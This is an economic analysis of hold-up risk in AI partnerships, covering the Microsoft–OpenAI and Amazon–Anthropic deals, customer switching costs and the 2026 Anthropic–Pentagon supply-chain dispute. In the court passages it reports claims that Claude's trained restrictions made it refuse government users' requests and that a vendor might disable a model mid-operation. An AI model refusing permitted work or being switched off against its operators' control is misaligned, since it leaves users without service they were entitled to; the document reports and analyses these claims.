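In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, and OpenAI raised its AWS contract to $100 billion over eight years. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their agreements had always contemplated such partnerships, and that Azure remained the exclusive host of "stateless" interfaces to OpenAI's models, meaning interfaces that keep no memory of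 earlier requests. Amazon and OpenAI, however, were planning a "stateful" service, which would keep a memory of earlier requests.

By March Microsoft seemed less relaxed. Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026) relayed reports that Microsoft executives thought the arrangement broke the contract, at least in principle, and that the company was considering legal action. Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thought that OpenAI was exploiting a loophole in the distinction between the two kinds of service, and that the contract was unclear in places, "likely by design". Hart had suggested that parties sometimes leave gaps deliberately, and this gap became valuable once customers wanted agents that need memory.

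Microsoft did not sue (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). On 27 April the two companies changed their terms again. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, although they normally appear first on Azure (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a total that The Information reported as $38 billion. Those payments would previously have ended once AGI was verified, but they now continue regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

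In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described a new revision, but the terms it gave match those of April. In August, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, still gave April as the date of the latest amendment.

Microsoft still depends on OpenAI despite the looser terms. It earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. By one rough calculation, which relies on an estimate of the total, that was about 70% of its AI revenue. In the following quarter it earned $10 billion from the agreements, about 11% of all its revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

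### Hold-up, or the use of agreed rights

One can make a serious case that Microsoft held up OpenAI in 2025. Microsoft had obtained its veto for $1 billion, when OpenAI was a research laboratory in need of money. By 2025 the deal implied that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, and because the veto covered the whole company, it put at risk everything the staff had built since. The contract gave Microsoft the right to refuse but set no price for its consent. With the SoftBank deadline approaching, Microsoft obtained an enormous order for Azure, the end of the cap on its returns, and a licence that would continue after AGI. A new investor without a veto would have struggled to get all three.

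OpenAI arguably held up Microsoft too. By mid-2026 Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion and had held back its own AI teams to supply OpenAI with computing. OpenAI then used an unclear boundary in the contract to bring in Microsoft's largest cloud rival. Within six months of the October agreement, Microsoft had lost its exclusive licence and accepted a limit on its revenue share. OpenAI could hardly have won such terms in 2019, when, according to Nadella, nobody else would fund it.

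On the other side, OpenAI accepted Microsoft's veto in 2019 in return for Microsoft's money. It was OpenAI that wanted to change the bargain in 2025, and a company that asks its partner to give up an agreed protection should expect to give something in return. GeekWire's account does not show Microsoft threatening to cut off OpenAI's computing or raise its price, the obvious ways to exploit a customer that could not leave. In 2026 both sides gave something up. Wes Miller, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, saw the April amendment partly as a "mutual acknowledgement" that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. In Klein's terms, the relationship stayed within its self-enforcing range, because each company had too much future business with the other to risk a fight.

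The second reading fits 2025 somewhat better. OpenAI was vulnerable mainly because it had sold Microsoft a veto and then needed a quick decision. It would have needed Microsoft's consent even if it could have moved all its software to another cloud overnight, so its vulnerability was only weakly linked to a relationship-specific investment. The dispute over stateful services is closer to the textbook case, because it concerned a gap in the contract that became more valuable after Microsoft had invested. But Microsoft had publicly accepted deals of this kind, and it received something in return for the amendment.

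### Whether anyone invested less

Microsoft has kept spending heavily, which would be surprising if hold-up had seriously damaged the partnership. Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump* (2026) reported that Microsoft spent $37.5 billion on capital projects in the last quarter of 2025. 陆 put expected capital spending for 2026 at $175 billion for Microsoft and about $220 billion for Amazon. Yicai had reported a week earlier that Microsoft was lowering its forecast for the year, but a company can do that for many reasons, and Amazon had just raised its own. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reported that its contracted orders from business customers grew by 73% in the year to September 2026, to $677 billion.

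High spending does not prove that the companies invested efficiently. They might have spent more, or spent differently, if neither had feared being held up by the other. Klein and colleagues expected companies with this fear to keep standby capacity, and there is some evidence of that. In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, presented them as a way to rely less on OpenAI. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that using several compute providers gave it "resilience" and "compute certainty".

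Both precautions also have ordinary explanations. Microsoft can control its costs better with its own models, and its customers want a choice. OpenAI needed more computing than one supplier could offer. In *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*, Foley (2025) reported that Microsoft expected to be short of cloud capacity until at least June 2026. The restructuring also took ten months from announcement to completion, but it is unclear how much of that time was spent bargaining with Microsoft. The evidence so far suggests a large transfer of money and rights, and perhaps some waste from duplicated effort.

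### Which assets are specific to one partner

Compute providers may be spending heavily partly because they can reuse much of what they buy. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending goes on short-lived assets, mainly general-purpose chips. FTC staff quoted an unnamed cloud company as saying that it could resell or use internally any AI infrastructure built for its partner, even if the partner defaulted. In the printing press example, this is like having other publishers ready to pay nearly the same price, so the appropriable quasi-rent is small.

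That confidence depends on demand staying high. In January 2026 OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. If OpenAI could not pay, a lot of capacity would come onto the market at once, quite possibly when other AI companies were also in trouble. Chips that suit any customer can still be what Williamson calls dedicated assets if the supplier bought so many because of one customer's orders.

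Data-centre buildings and power connections last longer and cannot be moved, but they tie their owner to a place more than to a particular partner. Unlike a power station beside a coal mine, a data centre can serve distant customers over a network. Its owner would be more exposed to hold-up if it had chosen a remote site or an unusual design to suit a single developer.

Custom chips tie a developer more closely to its compute supplier. Developers can use Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs only through those companies' own clouds. The software for programming Trainium does not work on other makers' chips, so a developer that leaves Amazon must rewrite part of its code as well as move its data. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, also works only with Nvidia's chips, but several clouds rent those out, so a developer that uses CUDA depends on Nvidia but not on any one cloud. A supplier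 can also come to depend on a developer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, helps Amazon design future Trainium chips, and a chip tuned to one developer's models may suit others less well.

Besides these technical switching costs, the FTC staff identified contractual ones. Developers had promised to spend billions with the cloud companies that invested in them, some had accepted exclusivity, and a departing customer might have to pay to take its data out. The staff thought the combination could turn developers into long-term customers. This is good evidence of lock-in, but the staff did not find that any provider had used it to demand better terms.

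In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, called the part of the report on switching costs speculative and advised readers to skip it. They had a point about its forecasts, since the staff had studied only three partnerships and said they had not fully analyzed competition, but the facts about incompatible chips do not depend on those forecasts. Britain's competition authority investigated Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and closed both cases, while the European Commission and the French authority opened wider inquiries. Competition authorities mainly ask whether a partnership harms rivals and customers, so they could clear one that leaves one partner able to exploit the other.

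### Anthropic's several suppliers

Anthropic has tried to avoid relying on one supplier. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and it has not given Amazon the kind of rights to its technology that OpenAI gave Microsoft. The law firm BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) called this "managed dependence". The firm also wrote that revenue sharing between Anthropic and Amazon had not been widely reported, but FTC staff cited press reports of revenue sharing in all three partnerships they studied, including Amazon's with Anthropic.

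Anthropic has already invested in making its models run on different chips, so its threat to switch suppliers is more credible than OpenAI's would have been in 2020. This protection requires engineers to support several systems at once, and it has limits. BCLP noted that moving a model's training to another type of chip takes considerable effort and may reduce performance, although running a finished model elsewhere is easier. When chips are scarce, a rival cloud may also not have enough capacity for a customer of Anthropic's size.

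Anthropic has nevertheless made long commitments. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. The promise gives Amazon some assurance that its custom chips will have a buyer, as the long contracts in Joskow's study did for coal suppliers. The contract protects Anthropic only as far as it also fixes prices and capacity.

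Another of Anthropic's suppliers, SpaceX, owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy $45 billion of computing from SpaceX. Jing argued that SpaceX could exploit Anthropic's dependence by degrading the service, limiting capacity or changing prices at a critical moment, and that this power might distort Anthropic's behaviour even if SpaceX never used it. Jing gave no example of SpaceX using it this way, and SpaceX would risk losing a very large customer if it did. But a supplier that competes with its customer can gain from a hold-up through both better terms and the customer's weaker products, so the value of future business may restrain it less.

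## Whether AI companies can hold up their customers and governments, or be held up by them

AI companies are suppliers as well as customers, and the businesses and governments that buy from them can come to depend on them. A business that builds on a model connects its software to the developer's interface. It also writes prompts, which are instructions for the model, and tests them until the results are reliable. The same prompts may work less well on a rival's model, so a business that switches has to test everything again. Its staff also get used to one model's strengths and mistakes. In government work, a replacement may need months of security checks before anyone can use it.

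Some of these switching costs are smaller than they look. Cloud platforms offer several developers' models through similar interfaces, so changing the connection can take little work. Developers also regularly retire old models, which forces customers to retest their prompts even if they stay. Switching developers at that point may take little more work than upgrading.

### How hard it is to switch

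President Trump unintentionally tested these costs in February 2026, when he ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists some of the results among its undisputed facts. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems in about a week. A company serving the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model, although it had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year. The military gave itself about six months. Trade associations told the court that some contractors would have to re-engineer the products they sold to the government.

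The cost of switching models seems to depend mostly on how deeply a customer has built the model into its own systems. The Treasury stopped using Claude quickly, which shows only that the department could manage without it. The court had no evidence on how well the replacements worked.

The Republican chairs of two US House committees were more pessimistic. In a November 2026 report, they warned that American companies would need years to remove the Chinese models they were adopting, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs wanted to bar these models from federal contract work, so they had reason to stress the difficulty.

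Even if they are right about lock-in, these open-weight models leave less room for a hold-up, because anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot raise the price of a copy the customer already has, or take it back. The customer depends on the developer only for later versions.

Federal purchasing rules address lock-in through contract terms. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to seek terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and transparent prices. Portability improves an agency's outside option, and agreed prices close a gap in the contract that the supplier could exploit, but neither ensures that a rival's model will respond to old prompts in the same way. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, and the most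 serious dispute of this kind was over military use.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic developed Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) started using it in March 2025. Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

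Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on another military platform, GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

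Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order to federal agencies, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

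### What each side feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made the Department's case in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed its red lines. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

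Thayer (2026) defended the Department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over the lawful uses of a product the military cannot do without.

In economic terms, this is a buyer's fear of hold-up. The military builds a model into its systems, an unforeseen need arises during an operation, and the supplier can then set conditions when delay would do the most harm. The two sides argued about national security and free speech, so describing their positions in terms of hold-up is an interpretation. Hegseth came close to describing hold-up himself, though, when he wrote that American forces would never be "held hostage" by technology companies.

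Anthropic objected that the Department wanted to change terms that had been in place for two years. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

In court, Anthropic mainly contested the penalties. Its lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the Department could simply stop buying a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic's position can be read as a supplier's fear of hold-up, because it had adapted its models and obtained security approvals that were worth much less outside government, and its customer then demanded new terms.

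### What the courts decided

Because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

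| Issue | California, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system |
| Whether Anthropic met it | No: the law concerns covert acts, and Anthropic stated its position openly | Yes: restrictions built into Claude could stop it from performing as the military needed |
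| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion were enough |

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement, because the judges also stressed different facts. The California district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Department's systems. The Department tests each new model before installing it. By August the government's lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic had a backdoor.

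Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

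Both accounts can be true, because a model that nobody can alter from outside may still refuse a task. But the examples of trouble in the California record are fairly weak. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation.

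Dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had aimed the statute at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, highlighted this warning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If the decision stands, the Department will have more leverage over every technology supplier that wants to limit how the military uses its product.

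The California ruling, which the law firm Jones Walker described as making the March injunction permanent, lifted Trump's order for most of the agencies involved. Anthropic therefore remains shut out of the Department's supply chain, but much of the rest of the government can buy from it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

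### Whether either side was held up

Anthropic did not hold up the Department, although the Department's fear of a hold-up was reasonable. Anthropic asked for no extra money and wanted to keep two restrictions that had been there from the start. The contract stated both explicitly, although the parties could still disagree about borderline cases. Settling exceptions by telephone during an operation would have given Anthropic real leverage, and the Department had good reason to avoid that arrangement.

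The "all lawful uses" clause would have removed this risk by giving the Department nearly all the residual control rights. Property-rights theory would not automatically favour giving those rights to the buyer. Each side had an argument for keeping some of them, because the Department knew more about its operations and Anthropic knew more about how its models fail.

It is harder to decide whether the Department held up Anthropic. The demand for the clause does not look like a hold-up, because the Department first made it over a new deployment. Hegseth's January order also demanded the same terms from all AI suppliers, including any that had invested nothing in military work, so the Department was not exploiting one supplier's sunk costs.

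The ultimatum went further, but most of its force came from Hegseth's threat to stop other companies from trading with Anthropic, rather than from Anthropic's investment. In an ordinary hold-up, a partner threatens only to stop trading itself. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

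The government's lawyers later described the measures more narrowly, saying that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. But the government had already made the threat, and much of it could also have harmed a company that had never sold anything to the military. The threat is therefore better described as the use of state power to win a contract dispute than as a hold-up in the strict sense.

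How much the Department depended on Anthropic is also uncertain. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break, which suggests that the Department had a good outside option for new work. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Amodei wrote to his employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater", but he was describing a rival's deal.

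The government's outside option looks worse for systems already in use. The 180-day deadline shows how long officials were prepared to wait, but replacing the systems may take more or less time than that. Better evidence is that Hegseth insisted on continued service during the transition, and that Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. The government would have had little need for such a threat if it could have switched easily.

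Officials also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the National Security Agency, part of the Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

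The dispute caused waste. Contractors spent money replacing a model they had chosen, and the trade associations reported frozen partnerships and cancelled contracts. They also said their members feared similar treatment. So far there is no sign that AI companies have invested less in government work as a result, and OpenAI's agreement suggests that they have not.

### Why a government's promises are hard to rely on

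A company has fewer protections in a contract with a government than in one with a private customer. Most federal procurement contracts let the government terminate them for its own convenience. The government then pays for the work done and some of the costs of stopping, but not for the profits the supplier expected to earn later. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did.

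Winning in court may not restore the relationship either. Lin's March injunction suspended the penalties but did not require the Department to use Claude, and she accepted that it could choose its own suppliers. American courts do sometimes make the government pay for breaking its promises. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings institutions because Congress had changed the accounting rules they were promised, but the ruling came seven years after the change.

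The economist Raymond Vernon described a related problem, the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A country that wants a foreign company to open a mine offers generous terms, because the company can still go elsewhere and does not know whether the mine will be profitable. Once the company has dug a profitable mine, it cannot take the mine away, so the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the ownership. The investment's success makes the original bargain obsolete. This is a hold-up in which one party also makes the law. Klein and colleagues had such investments in mind when they mentioned politically unstable countries.

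An AI model is unlike the mine because its developer can sell the same model to thousands of other customers, and the work specific to one government is a small part of the cost. A government may keep a working copy of a model after a dispute with its developer, but the copy soon falls behind newer models. Vernon himself expected companies to keep more of their bargaining power where technology changed quickly and the host country needed a continuing supply of it. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) found that manufacturers did not generally suffer the steady loss of power seen in mining and oil. The talks about Mythos fit Vernon's exception, because Anthropic had something new that the government wanted, even though officials had labelled the company a danger only weeks earlier.

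Vernon's argument is also about foreign companies, which can keep most of their business outside the host country's control. Anthropic is American, and the US government has power over its headquarters and many of its customers. This gave Hegseth leverage that did not depend on how much Anthropic had invested in military work. A better model can only partly offset that leverage.

Data centres are more like Vernon's mine. Once a company has built one abroad, the host government can raise its taxes, restrict its power supply or set conditions on what it may run. But the chips become outdated within a few years, so the owner regularly has to decide whether to buy new ones, and may install them in another country if the government demands too much.
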